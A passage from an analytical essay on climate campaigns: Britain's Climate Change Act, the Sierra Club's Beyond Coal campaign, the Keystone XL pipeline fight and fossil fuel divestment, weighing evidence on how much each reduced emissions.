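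The Act therefore relies mostly on embarrassment. An official told Carter and Jacobs that ministers felt they couldn't really do less than the committee recommended. The Treasury had misgivings about the first budgets, but the Labour government accepted them in 2009, and the Conservative-led coalition accepted the next one in 2011.

### What happened to emissions

British emissions have fallen by more than 40 percent since the Act. In 2009 they were about a fifth below 1990 levels, judging by the government's calculation that a further cut of 18 percent would bring them to 34 percent below. By 2024 they were 54.2 percent below 1990 levels (Ward 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). The annual fall in tonnes was about twice as large after the Act as before it.

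It is much harder to say how much of this the Act caused. The financial crisis began at almost the same time and would have cut emissions anyway. European Union leaders had also agreed in March 2007 to targets that required Britain to cut its emissions by 34 percent by 2020. The Act's target for 2020 was the same, so Britain would have had much the same goal for the Act's first decade without it.

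Other countries provide only a rough comparison. Ward reports that emissions, excluding forests and land use, fell between 1990 and 2024 by 50.3 percent in Britain, 45.4 percent in Germany, 28.8 percent in France and 4.9 percent in the United States. Britain's reduction was the largest in the G7, but Germany came close and had no framework climate law until 2019. Britain's total also includes reductions from the switch to gas in the 1990s, which the Conservatives had set off by liberalising the electricity market and which had nothing to do with climate policy.

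The evidence that the Act changed policy is better. Carter and Jacobs compare the government's climate programme of March 2006 with its plan of July 2009. The new measures in the 2006 programme would have cut emissions by 2 to 3 million tonnes a year, and those in the 2009 plan by more than 9 million. Ministers had also been ready to approve a new coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent, but in April 2009 Ed Miliband, David's brother and the first energy and climate secretary, banned new coal plants unless they captured at least part of their carbon dioxide. Here too, the Act shares the credit with the EU targets and the campaign against Kingsnorth. The Act very likely caused some of the fall in emissions, but I would not trust any precise figure based on these comparisons.

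The Act may have mattered more abroad than at home, since Britain produces less than 1 percent of the world's emissions. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with framework climate laws, up from four in 2008, and New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based theirs on the British one. This count does not measure how far those laws have reduced emissions.

### The end of the consensus

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, now in opposition under Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act and abolish the committee. The party's briefing on the pledge, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), blames the Act for high energy bills and the loss of industry. It proposes an energy strategy that puts cheap energy first, while keeping Britain in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

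One of the party's complaints is partly justified, because the Act counts only emissions produced in Britain. If a chemical plant closes and its customers import the same chemicals, the country gets closer to its target without any benefit to the climate. The complaint about bills is weaker. Britain's industrial energy prices are among the highest in the developed world, but Jim Watson of University College London told Carbon Brief that gas prices were the main cause of high bills. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, estimates the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or roughly £70 per person per year.

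The briefing also argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt unpopular policies, such as penalties that raise the price of gas boilers. The Act requires ministers to find policies that will meet the budgets, but it does not prescribe any of the ones the briefing criticizes. The bill was easy to support in 2006 because it did not specify policies. By 2025 governments had been choosing them for years, and opponents could blame the Act for any that voters disliked.

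Reform UK, a right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, is even more hostile to climate policy. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) reports that it would scrap the net zero target and cancel existing contracts with renewable energy producers. It also says the party had until recently led national polls for more than a year. DeSmog's *What has Reform UK Said About Climate Change?* (2026) notes that Farage's previous party, UKIP, promised to repeal the Act itself.

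Parliament's latest vote on a carbon budget showed how far the parties had moved apart. In June 2026, Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, set the seventh budget at 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87 percent below 1990 levels (Miliband 2026). The Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every Conservative and Reform MP who voted opposed it, whereas 131 Conservatives had voted for the Act in 2008. The day before the Commons vote, the House of Lords had passed a non-binding motion regretting the budget by 61 votes to 60. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists only one Conservative voting against the motion, Lord Deben, who as John Gummer had sponsored the original draft bill in 2005.

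The consensus had been valuable while it lasted. The Act survived five Conservative prime ministers, one of whom strengthened it. But the consensus was mainly among politicians. Between 2007 and 2010 only 5 to 10 percent of the public named the environment as a major national issue, and Carter and Jacobs think the parties were competing over their image and responding to campaign groups more than seeking votes. After 2008, Friends of the Earth's other campaigners wanted their resources back, and the organisation turned to rainforests, food and bees.

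Competition between parties helped create the Climate Change Act and could now lead to its repeal. In 2006 the Conservatives were trying to look greener than Labour, but by 2025 they were losing ground to Reform, which campaigned against net zero. In their briefing, the Conservatives deny that they were following Reform and say they began to change course while still in government. Repeal would need a new act of Parliament. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that it would breach Britain's international obligations unless similar commitments replaced the old ones. Such a breach might expose a government to legal challenges, but it would not stop Parliament from passing the repeal. The next general election is due by August 2029.

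## The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign

When the Senate gave up on a national emissions cap in 2010, the Sierra Club was already pursuing a strategy that did not depend on Congress. The club, one of America's oldest environmental groups, tried to close coal-fired power plants one at a time through hearings, lawsuits and local organising. This was an outside strategy, although the club's lawyers spent much of their time at government hearings.

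The journalist Michael Grunwald reports in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2010 to about a seventh by 2025. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall the campaign caused. Since May 2025, the federal government has been ordering coal plants to stay open.

### From new plants to old ones

In the early 2000s a White House task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney called for 200 new coal plants. A coal plant can run for 50 years or more, so the Sierra Club organised volunteers and lawyers across the country against the proposals. Opponents packed regulatory hearings, pestered local media, protested at state legislatures and filed legal challenges. By 2016 the campaign's director was claiming in the Sierra Club's *This Is What Winning Looks Like* that 184 proposals had been defeated.

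The campaign benefited from the financial crisis of 2008, after which utilities lowered their forecasts of electricity demand and struggled to justify new plants of any kind. Tom Sanzillo, a former New York state official who has worked with the campaign, argues in a passage quoted by Grist that economic trends made coal only somewhat vulnerable, and that activists turned that vulnerability into defeat. He may be right, but the figure of 184 doesn't separate the plants that activists stopped from those that utilities would have dropped anyway.

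The club then turned to existing plants, and in 2011 a $50 million grant from Michael Bloomberg made Beyond Coal a formal campaign. It fought mainly before state utility commissions. In much of the United States, a power company has a local monopoly, and a commission decides what it may charge. If the company wants to spend $500 million on an old coal plant, it asks the commission to let it recover the money from customers, usually with a profit on top. Customers therefore bear much of the risk that the plant will be a bad investment. But the request also opens a legal case, and outsiders who join it can demand documents and question executives under oath.

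New federal rules on air pollution forced many companies to make such requests. Slides by Gloria Smith (2014) set out the resulting argument for a 473 MW unit in Oklahoma. They add the cost of each piece of equipment the unit might need, such as scrubbers for sulphur and filters for mercury, to its running cost, then compare the total with the cost of gas and wind power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run and new equipment would add $20. Wind power at $45 would cost more than the old plant but less than the upgraded one.

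This argument won the campaign allies who had no interest in the climate. Large electricity users wanted lower bills, and they could support the Sierra Club's case without endorsing its aims. Unlike the companies whose support USCAP had needed, they did not have to accept a limit on their own emissions.

One awkward ally was the gas industry, which also wanted coal plants to close. Critics attacked the Sierra Club for having accepted the industry's donations. Grunwald sat in on a strategy meeting between a campaign lawyer and a gas-industry group. The campaign now opposes new gas plants, but it focused on coal at the time.

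### Oklahoma Gas and Electric

In 2015 Oklahoma Gas and Electric (OG&E) asked for the largest rate increase in the state's history to upgrade an inefficient coal plant. Kristin Henry, a Beyond Coal lawyer, cross-examined one of its executives, who admitted that coal shipped from Wyoming already cost the company more per kilowatt-hour than Oklahoma wind power. Companies as far away as Florida were buying that wind power for less.

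Henry then asked about the forecasts behind the plan. The executive hesitated, then confirmed that OG&E had assumed there would be no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the Obama administration was finalising four that year.

She asked nothing about climate change or even public health. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of industrial users made similar arguments. One of those users was a factory owned by Koch Industries, whose owners had fought cap-and-trade. Later that year the commission rejected the plan.

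Scott Pruitt, Oklahoma's attorney general and later head of the EPA under Donald Trump, appealed the decision. Under heavy pressure, the all-Republican commission reversed itself. Henry took the case to the Oklahoma Supreme Court and won in 2018, but OG&E had gone ahead with the upgrade, and the commission eventually approved large rate increases to pay for it. A later Sierra Club report found that the plant earned $1.2 billion less over five years than the company had predicted, because it was often broken down or too expensive to run. That is the campaign's own figure, but it fits what Henry argued at the hearing.

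Commissions can have reasons other than economics to save a coal plant. Aspuru, an economist at the University of Vienna, studied American coal plants from 2008 to 2019 and found that regulators approved upgrades mainly to support local mines. Support for local mines cannot be the whole explanation in Oklahoma, where the coal came from Wyoming.

### Two years per unit

*Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) gives the most direct estimate of the campaign's effect. It studies American coal-fired units from January 2008 to September 2016, when 348 units retired or switched to gas. (A unit is one boiler and its generator, and a plant often has several.)

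Drake and York used an accelerated failure time model, a method for studying how long things last. In simplified form, it is:

log(lifetime) = a + b × (targeted by the campaign) + other factors + error

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the lifetime, each factor lengthens or shortens a unit's life by a percentage. If b is −0.038, for example, targeting multiplies the expected lifetime by about 0.963, so a unit that would have run for 55 years closes after 53. The model also includes units still running in 2016. Nobody knows when those will close, but they had lasted at least until then, and leaving them out would make coal units look shorter-lived than they are.

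Drake and York estimate that the campaign took an average of 24.4 months off the life of each unit it targeted, the largest effect per unit of anything they examined. The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, a federal limit on pollution that drifts across state lines, took off about 21 months per unit but covered far more units. In their summary for The Conversation, they put the rule's total effect at 1,170 years of operation, which implies roughly 670 units at 21 months each. They concluded that federal policy was the more effective route to lower emissions.

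More surprisingly, they found no evidence that low gas prices hastened closures, but found that less volatile prices did. This makes sense if owners treat closure as irreversible. When gas is cheap but might soon be expensive again, it can pay to keep an unprofitable coal unit. Once gas prices look stable, owners have less reason to wait. So even in this study, the gas market helped to close coal plants.

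### The case for cheap gas

Other economists attribute nearly all of coal's decline to cheaper gas. American coal production fell from 1,172 million short tons in 2008 to 739 million in 2016, while fracking helped to cut the price that power companies paid for gas by about two-thirds. In *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018) attribute 92 percent of the fall in production to the price of gas relative to coal, and 6 percent to environmental regulation.

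The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Coglianese and colleagues measure tons of coal produced, while Drake and York measure plant retirements. When gas gets cheaper, a power company can run its coal plant for fewer hours, so coal production falls even though the plant stays open.

Coglianese and colleagues also looked directly at closures and found a much larger role for regulation. Between early 2011 and early 2012, after the EPA issued a rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants, owners added 7.2 gigawatts (GW) to the coal capacity they planned to retire in 2015. The change in expected fuel prices explained only 2.0 GW. They attribute the other 5.2 GW to the mercury rule, though with a standard error of 3.4 GW. Beyond Coal became a formal campaign during that period, and they did not measure activism separately, so some of the 5.2 GW could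 be due to the campaign.

Its figure for gas is also at the high end. Coglianese and colleagues cite an analysis by Houser, Bordoff and Marsten that attributes 49 percent of the decline in coal use to cheap gas, 26 percent to weak demand for electricity and 18 percent to renewables. The figures differ partly because that analysis compares actual coal use with the government's 2006 forecast, made before the recession, and so counts the shortfall in electricity demand as a cause.

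Cheap gas very probably explains most of the fall in the amount of coal burned. But a plant that burns less coal because gas is cheap can burn more when gas gets expensive, as American plants did in 2012 and 2013. The campaign may have mattered most by getting plants closed, which made temporary reductions permanent, and a study of tonnage up to 2016 would mostly miss that effect.

### Did the campaign pick dying plants?

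Grunwald reports that Beyond Coal went after the least efficient plants, which makes the two-year estimate harder to trust.

The plants that closed were weaker than those that stayed open. Davis, Holladay and Sims (2021), in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, found that the generators that retired in the 2010s had a median capacity of 115 MW, compared with 350 MW for those that kept operating. The retired generators were also about 13 years older on average, weighted by capacity. A statistical model can adjust for size and age, which are in public records. It is harder to adjust for what the campaign's lawyers learned from company documents, or for a rumour that an owner was about to give up.

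Davis and colleagues also estimate that a carbon tax of $51 per ton would bring the typical closure forward by only about two years. The comparison is loose because their forecast covers a later set of generators. But if Drake and York are right, a group of lawyers and organisers sped up the closure of each unit they targeted by about as much as a substantial carbon tax would. That would be an extraordinary achievement, which is a reason to suspect that some of the effect comes from the choice of targets.

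The delay between announcing a closure and carrying it out biases the estimate the other way. Davis and colleagues found that the median generator retired three years after its owner announced the closure, so many of the campaign's victories from 2014 onwards would not have led to closures by September 2016. Two years per unit is still probably too high, since the choice of targets affects the whole period and the delay mainly affects its end.

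### What two years is worth

Suppose a campaign closes a 500 MW coal unit two years early. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that American coal plants produced 50 to 60 percent of their maximum output for most of the 2010s, and 42.1 percent in 2023. At 50 percent, the unit would generate 500 × 8,760 × 0.5 = 2.19 million megawatt-hours a year, or 4.38 million over two years. The table uses emissions of one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.36 tonnes for gas, a rounded figure from *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026).

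| What replaces the lost electricity | Emissions avoided over two years (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only wind and solar | 4.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| 60 percent gas, 40 percent other coal units | 1.7 |

The last row includes Drake and York's estimate that surviving coal units replaced 40 percent of the electricity that retired units had generated. With that included, the saving is less than two-fifths of the simple figure, and methane leaking from gas wells and pipelines would reduce it further. A 500 MW unit is also large. For a 115 MW unit, the median among those that closed, the figure in the last row would be about 0.4 million tonnes.

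Savings of this size add up over hundreds of units. Drake and York estimate that the retirements they studied cut emissions by 104 to 178 million tonnes a year, after allowing for replacement power. That figure covers closures from all causes, so only part of the reduction is due to Beyond Coal.

### Retired, or only announced

The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* page currently lists 140 active plants and 390 "retired/proposed to retire". The second number combines plants that have closed with plants whose owners have only said they will close them.

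*How to retire coal, smarter and faster* (Herrick 2025) describes a study that counted 198 active coal plants, 114 of which the researchers expected to operate through 2035. If the study and the campaign are counting the same 530 plants, about 330 had closed and nearly 60 of the 390 were still running.

The distinction matters because owners change their minds. At the start of 2025, they planned to retire 8.5 GW of coal capacity that year. The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, found that they delayed the retirement of 4.8 GW and cancelled the retirement of 1.1 GW. The remaining 2.6 GW closed, the lowest annual total since 2010, according to Industrial Info Resources. Owners planned to retire another 6.4 GW in 2026, but the EIA (2026) warned that those plans were less certain than usual.

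### The emergency orders

In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available. The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it keep a power plant running in an emergency for up to 90 days at a time. It has renewed the Campbell order each time the order expired, and has issued similar orders for coal plants in Indiana, Colorado, Washington and Florida. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating* (2026) justifies the Indiana orders as necessary for reliable and affordable electricity.

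The Sierra Club, other environmental groups and several states sued. On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3–0 in their favor (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges held that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority. They wrote that its definition of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). According to Earthjustice, which represented the Sierra Club in the case, the court left long-term planning to states and grid operators (*Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants*, 2026).

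The plant kept running. On 13 November the department issued its seventh order for Campbell, which lasts until 12 February 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). The department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By mid-November the court had not decided whether to do so, and the dispute could reach the Supreme Court (Daly, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, 2026). Henry, who told Grunwald that "sometimes we lose on the politics," had a similar experience in Oklahoma, where she also won in court but the plant kept running.

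The two sides also disagree about who benefits. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) presents the November order as a way to reduce energy costs. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reports that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping its Campbell plant open. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the plant has ever prevented a blackout.

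The orders are only part of the reversal. The EIA reports that they covered about 3.2 GW of the coal capacity due to close in 2025, and that the owners of three other plants, totaling 2.2 GW, chose to postpone closure. The administration has also repealed federal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and in June 2026 it announced nearly $700 million in support for coal plants and coal exports.

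### Data centres

Some owners have a commercial reason to wait, because electricity demand is growing again. Companies are building data centres to train and run AI systems, and many experts expect AI to raise national electricity demand by as much as 10 percent, according to Grunwald. Utilities are planning for much more. The Sierra Club calculates that their proposals would more than double the country's generating capacity, which suggests that many utilities are planning for customers they will never have.

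The growth is already affecting old plants. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Rising electricity demand is leading utilities to keep dirty power plants online* (2026), an advocacy group's statement, blames data centres for delaying the move to a cleaner grid. It is hard to say how many plants would have closed without the data centres, because the emergency orders and weaker pollution rules arrived at the same time.

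Rising electricity demand weakens an argument that had worked for the campaign since 2008. When demand was flat, its lawyers could tell a commission that nobody needed a coal plant. Now they have to show that something else can replace it in time. The cost argument still works, because the average American coal plant is 45 years old and getting more expensive to run, while wind, solar and batteries have become much cheaper. But the administration has cut subsidies for wind and solar and made new projects harder to build.

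Beyond Coal spends as much effort on getting clean power built as on getting coal plants closed. In Minnesota, it had helped persuade the utility Xcel Energy to promise to retire all its coal plants in the state by 2030. In 2023, Xcel proposed to meet new demand from AI with nearly as much new gas as wind, and hardly any solar or storage. The campaign challenged the plan before state regulators, and Xcel eventually agreed to delay all but one small gas plant, double the wind and build five times as much solar as it first proposed. The campaign's director, Laurie Williams, says the changes saved customers $1.5 billion.

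## The Keystone XL pipeline fight and fossil fuel divestment

Beyond Coal sought a large cumulative effect by campaigning to close hundreds of power plants. 350.org, which the writer Bill McKibben and other organisers founded in the late 2000s, chose its targets partly for their symbolism. It helped make opposition to the Keystone XL oil pipeline a national cause, then asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Both were outsider campaigns. The Keystone campaign got the decision it wanted, although two companies now plan a smaller pipeline that would reuse some of the old one. The divestment campaign has persuaded more than 1,500 institutions to make some kind of pledge.

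### Why a pipeline

In 2007 McKibben and his colleagues coordinated events in more than 1,400 American communities to ask Congress to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* summarises the communication scholar J. Robert Cox's complaint that the organisers seemed to assume politicians would act once enough citizens had raised the alarm, and that they had no plan for pressuring anyone in particular. In 2010 cap-and-trade failed in the Senate and Republicans won the House, so there was little point in appealing to Congress.

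The Canadian company TransCanada proposed the Keystone XL pipeline in 2008 to carry crude oil from Hardisty, Alberta, to refineries in the Midwest and on the Texas coast. Much of the oil would come from Alberta's oil sands, where extraction takes more energy than at ordinary wells. Because the pipeline crossed the border, it needed a presidential permit. Its opponents therefore had to persuade only Barack Obama, whereas USCAP had needed 60 senators to pass a climate bill. Obama was also about to ask environmentally minded voters to re-elect him. Delay helped the opponents too, because TransCanada could not build the pipeline until he approved it.

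In August and September 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people during two weeks of sit-ins outside the White House. The Canadian Press' *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama* (2026) names the actors Margot Kidder and Daryl Hannah among those arrested and describes the pipeline as a proxy for the wider fight over climate change.

People along the route had more immediate objections. Nebraska ranchers did not want a foreign company taking land by compulsory purchase or risking a spill into their groundwater. Indigenous nations also feared for their water, and for land that treaties had promised them. The two groups formed the Cowboy and Indian Alliance, which put up tipis on the National Mall in Washington in April 2014. Like the factory owners who sided with Beyond Coal in Oklahoma, many of the ranchers had no great interest in the climate, but they helped the campaign both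 by attracting publicity and by going to court. That April, the State Department, which reviewed permits for cross-border pipelines, put off its decision because a lawsuit by Nebraska landowners had left the route uncertain.

Obama first turned the pipeline down in January 2012, saying that a deadline set by congressional Republicans left too little time to review it. In 2015 he vetoed a bill that would have forced approval, and that November, weeks before the Paris climate conference, he rejected the project. He argued that approving it would undercut American leadership on climate change. Donald Trump revived the pipeline in 2017, but lawsuits held up construction. Joe Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office in January 2021, and the company, by then called TC Energy, abandoned the project. The Alberta government had put $1.5 billion into it and guaranteed $6 billion in loans,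 according to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026).

*Anti-fossil Fuel Activism and Climate Change* (Cheon, 2026) credits the campaign with delaying the pipeline and eventually halting it. The case for this is unusually good because in October 2010, before the protests, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had said that her department was inclined to approve Keystone XL, and similar projects had gone through with little fuss. Low oil prices made the rejection easier in 2015, but they do not explain why a routine permit had already taken seven years.

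### Would the oil have moved anyway?

The government's analysts doubted that the decision would affect the climate much. In January 2014 the State Department concluded that approving or rejecting any one pipeline was unlikely to significantly change how fast companies extracted the oil sands, because other pipelines or trains would carry the oil if Keystone XL did not.

Opponents replied that the alternatives cost more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new oil sands project can produce a barrel for $58 and sell it in Texas for $70. If shipping costs $8 a barrel by pipeline, the company makes $4. If it costs $14 by rail, the company loses $2 and does not start the project. If oil sold for $100 a barrel, the project would go ahead either way. The State Department accepted in its report that transport costs could hold back production if oil sold for roughly $65 to $75 a barrel. By early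 2015 the price had fallen below that range, and the Environmental Protection Agency asked the department to give the point more weight.

Over the following decade the State Department's prediction mostly came true. Canada produced about 3 million barrels of crude a day in 2011 and about 5 million in 2024. Companies moved more oil through existing pipelines and shipped some by train. In 2021 Enbridge finished replacing an old pipeline to Wisconsin, roughly doubling its capacity. The Canadian government bought the Trans Mountain pipeline to the Pacific to save its planned expansion, which opened in 2024. Together the two projects added more capacity than the 830,000 barrels a day planned for Keystone XL.

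But in late 2018 the pipelines out of Alberta were full, and Canadian heavy crude sold for over $40 a barrel less than the main American grade. Alberta ordered its producers to cut output from January 2019. For a while, a shortage of pipelines kept oil in the ground, as the protesters had said it would. The campaign against Keystone XL was only partly responsible for the shortage, because opponents had also blocked or delayed other Canadian pipelines.

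Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning the oil from a full Keystone XL would release roughly 130 million tonnes a year. Stopping the pipeline would avoid that amount only if all the oil stayed in the ground and no other country produced more. If other pipelines and trains carried 90 percent of the oil, and foreign producers replaced half of the rest, stopping it would avoid 6.5 million tonnes a year. Both fractions are guesses, and the true reduction could be even smaller. Nobody has shown that the campaign measurably reduced global emissions.

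Oil left underground in 2019 can still be extracted in 2025, so delay reduces emissions permanently only if demand falls before the oil is sold, or if the fight makes investors unwilling to fund the next pipeline.

### Precedent

The next pipeline is a good test of the second possibility. On 30 April 2026, Trump signed a border permit for a line that Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Permit for Oil Pipeline Echoing Keystone XL* (2026) called a quasi-revival of Keystone XL. South Bow, which TC Energy spun off in 2024, would build the Canadian part, using about 150 kilometres of pipe that TC Energy laid for the original project. Bridger Pipeline would carry the oil on to Wyoming by a different route. Fortune (2026) links the push for new pipelines to growing Canadian output and the war in Iran.

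Oil companies have signed 20-year contracts to ship 465,000 barrels a day on South Bow's proposed line, a little over half of Keystone XL's planned capacity. South Bow has not committed to building it and expects to decide in 2027. Its chief executive told analysts that it first needed "permit durability", or some assurance that a later president would not revoke its permit, as Biden did with Keystone XL. *South Bow Says Its U.S.-Canada Pipeline Awaits Donald Trump* (Graeber, 2026), a trade report, uses the term "sovereign risk" for the same problem. Richard Masson, who used to run Alberta's oil marketing agency, told Oil & Gas 360 (2026) that nothing guaranteed the next administration's support.

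The campaign set a precedent that worries companies, and it probably raises what lenders will charge. So far, it has not deterred customers.

On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law meant to remove much of that risk. It limits lawsuits over permits, shortens environmental reviews and protects permits that agencies have already issued. IANS's *Trump says Keystone XL pipeline will be completed* (2026) reports that he said an approval "cannot be revoked" under the new law and that Keystone XL would now be finished. In *Fact Focus* (2026), the Associated Press considers it unlikely that anyone will build the pipeline as first planned. The AP also found that about 1,000 people lost their jobs when Biden cancelled the project, whereas Trump had suggested some 50,000.

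The protection for permits was a priority for renewable energy companies and Democrats too, because the Trump administration had been obstructing wind and solar projects, according to Geman (2026) in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. The League of Conservation Voters and many other large environmental groups still lobbied against the law, partly because it makes gas pipelines easier to approve.

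The New Atlantis' *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot* argues that environmentalists have only themselves to blame now that Republicans are using permits and local opposition against renewables, as environmentalists did against fossil fuels. That overstates the influence of Keystone XL, since an administration so hostile to wind farms would probably have found these methods without an example. Still, replacing fossil fuels requires building many power lines, solar farms and wind turbines, so the climate movement has a lot to lose when cancelling approved projects becomes normal.

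### Starving companies of capital

In 2012 McKibben argued in *Rolling Stone* that fossil fuel companies owned far more coal, oil and gas than anyone could safely burn, and he called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". Students had already begun demanding that their universities divest, and 350.org then took up their demand. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that 749 institutions with $5.53 trillion in investments had joined by 2017. The total has since grown to almost $40 trillion. These figures count everything the institutions own, most of which was never in fossil fuels, and include pledges to drop only coal.

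Divestment could hurt a company politically or financially, though the financial effect is indirect. When a university sells shares in Exxon, another investor buys them, and Exxon's bank balance does not change. But if enough institutions sell, the share price has to fall to attract buyers. Those buyers pay less for the same future profits, so they earn a higher return. The company must then offer that higher return, known as its cost of capital, whenever it raises money. As the cost of capital rises, fewer new wells and mines are worth paying for.

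How far would it rise? Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, conclude that at current levels of divestment the effect is too small to matter. In a simplified form, the formula in Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides is:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ P × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

The result is the extra return that "dirty" companies must offer over "clean" ones. P is the return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, about 6 percent a year. D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, here 27 percent.

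If investors with a fraction g of total wealth refuse to hold dirty shares, the other investors must increase their holdings of those shares by a fraction g/(1 − g). The increase is about 2 percent if the divesting investors have 2 percent of the wealth, and 100 percent if they have half.

The last term, 1 − r², measures how much the other investors mind holding more dirty shares, where r is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. If the two always rose and fell together, an investor could swap one for the other at no extra risk, and divestment would have no effect. The measured correlation is 0.93, so 1 − r² is only about 0.14.

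Berk and van Binsbergen put g at 2 percent, which gives 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that had to earn 8 percent on a new project must now earn 8.0044 percent. On a billion-dollar project that comes to $44,000 a year. The formula gives these results for larger groups of divesting investors:

| Share of wealth that divests | Approximate rise in the cost of capital (basis points) |
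|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.4 |
| 33 percent | 11 |
| 50 percent | 22 |
| 80 percent | 88 |

The second row uses the highest estimate of socially responsible investment, which comes from the industry's own trade groups. Berk and van Binsbergen think more than 80 percent of the market would need to take part in divestment for it to have a significant effect.

They also checked the prediction against share prices. The largest social index fund follows the FTSE4Good US index, so it has to buy shares in any company that joins. The share prices of joining companies rose by about a quarter of one percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

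Their dirty companies are those the index leaves out, a much broader group than oil, gas and coal, but narrowing the group to fossil fuels changes the result very little. Fossil fuel shares move less closely with the rest of the market, which should make them harder to replace, but they are also a small part of the market. If they made up 5 percent of it and had a correlation of 0.6 with other shares (both invented figures), the formula would give 0.39 basis points.

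A better objection is that the model covers trading in existing shares, while many companies depend on new loans. In 2021 Cojoianu and colleagues found that in more than 30 countries, stronger divestment campaigns went along with less money for oil and gas companies at home. However, banks in those countries lent more to fossil fuel companies abroad, and total financing for oil and gas grew. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, list nine studies suggesting that climate-conscious investors have already changed companies' cost of capital, but call the question contentious because other investors may have offset the effect.

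### Could it make dirty companies dirtier?

Hartzmark and Shue argue that divestment might do harm if it succeeded in raising polluting companies' cost of capital. In an invented example, a cement maker can spend $100 million on a cleaner kiln that saves $15 million a year in fuel for ten years. If its cost of capital is 8 percent, those savings are worth $101 million today and it buys the kiln, but at 9 percent they are worth $96 million and it keeps the old one. Cleaner equipment tends to cost money now and pay off later, so a higher cost of capital favours keeping the old equipment.

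Their real example compares Travelers, an insurance company, with Martin Marietta, which makes building materials. In 2021 Travelers emitted about 33,000 tons of greenhouse gases and Martin Marietta about 5.1 million. A fund that moves money from Martin Marietta to Travelers can do almost nothing to reduce emissions at Travelers, which has hardly any to cut. Martin Marietta had been reducing its emissions per ton of cement. If financial trouble made it undo its progress since 2016, its emissions would rise by about a million tons, 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

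Hartzmark and Shue then tested the idea on a large set of companies. They used the share returns of other companies in the same industry to identify changes in financing that a company had not caused itself. The dirtiest fifth of companies cut their emissions relative to output when money became easier to raise, and increased them when they got into financial distress. The cleanest fifth barely reacted in either case.

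The results do not show that divestment raises total emissions, because Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per unit of output, and a company that can't raise money may also produce less. They say the net effect could go either way. Their measure also leaves out most of the damage an oil company does, because it covers emissions from the company's operations and the energy it buys but not from customers burning its products. An oil company with cheap capital might run cleaner refineries and also drill more wells. But Hartzmark and Shue cite research by Gilje and colleagues finding that oil and gas companies in financial distress brought drilling forward.

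Critics of divestment sometimes use both arguments at once, but the two are in tension. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, divestment changes the cost of capital by far too little to make a cement company cancel a kiln. Hartzmark and Shue's warning would matter for a much larger movement, or for one that persuaded banks to stop lending. All four researchers see more promise in investors who keep money in dirty companies and use it to change them.

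### Making the industry a pariah

McKibben hoped that divestment would weaken fossil fuel companies "financially, but even more politically". If respected universities and churches refused to own shares in these companies, politicians might stop listening to the industry. On this view, divestment can work even if a hedge fund buys the shares a university sells, because the public announcement matters more than who owns them.

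Schifeling and Hoffman looked for this effect in the press. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that they analysed about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They used software to map which people and issues appeared together, and scored each issue by how central it was to the debate. From late 2012, McKibben, 350.org and divestment moved quickly from the edge of the map towards the centre, and more moderate ideas moved with them. Scores rose by an average of 97 percent for traditionally liberal issues and by 134 percent for a carbon tax.

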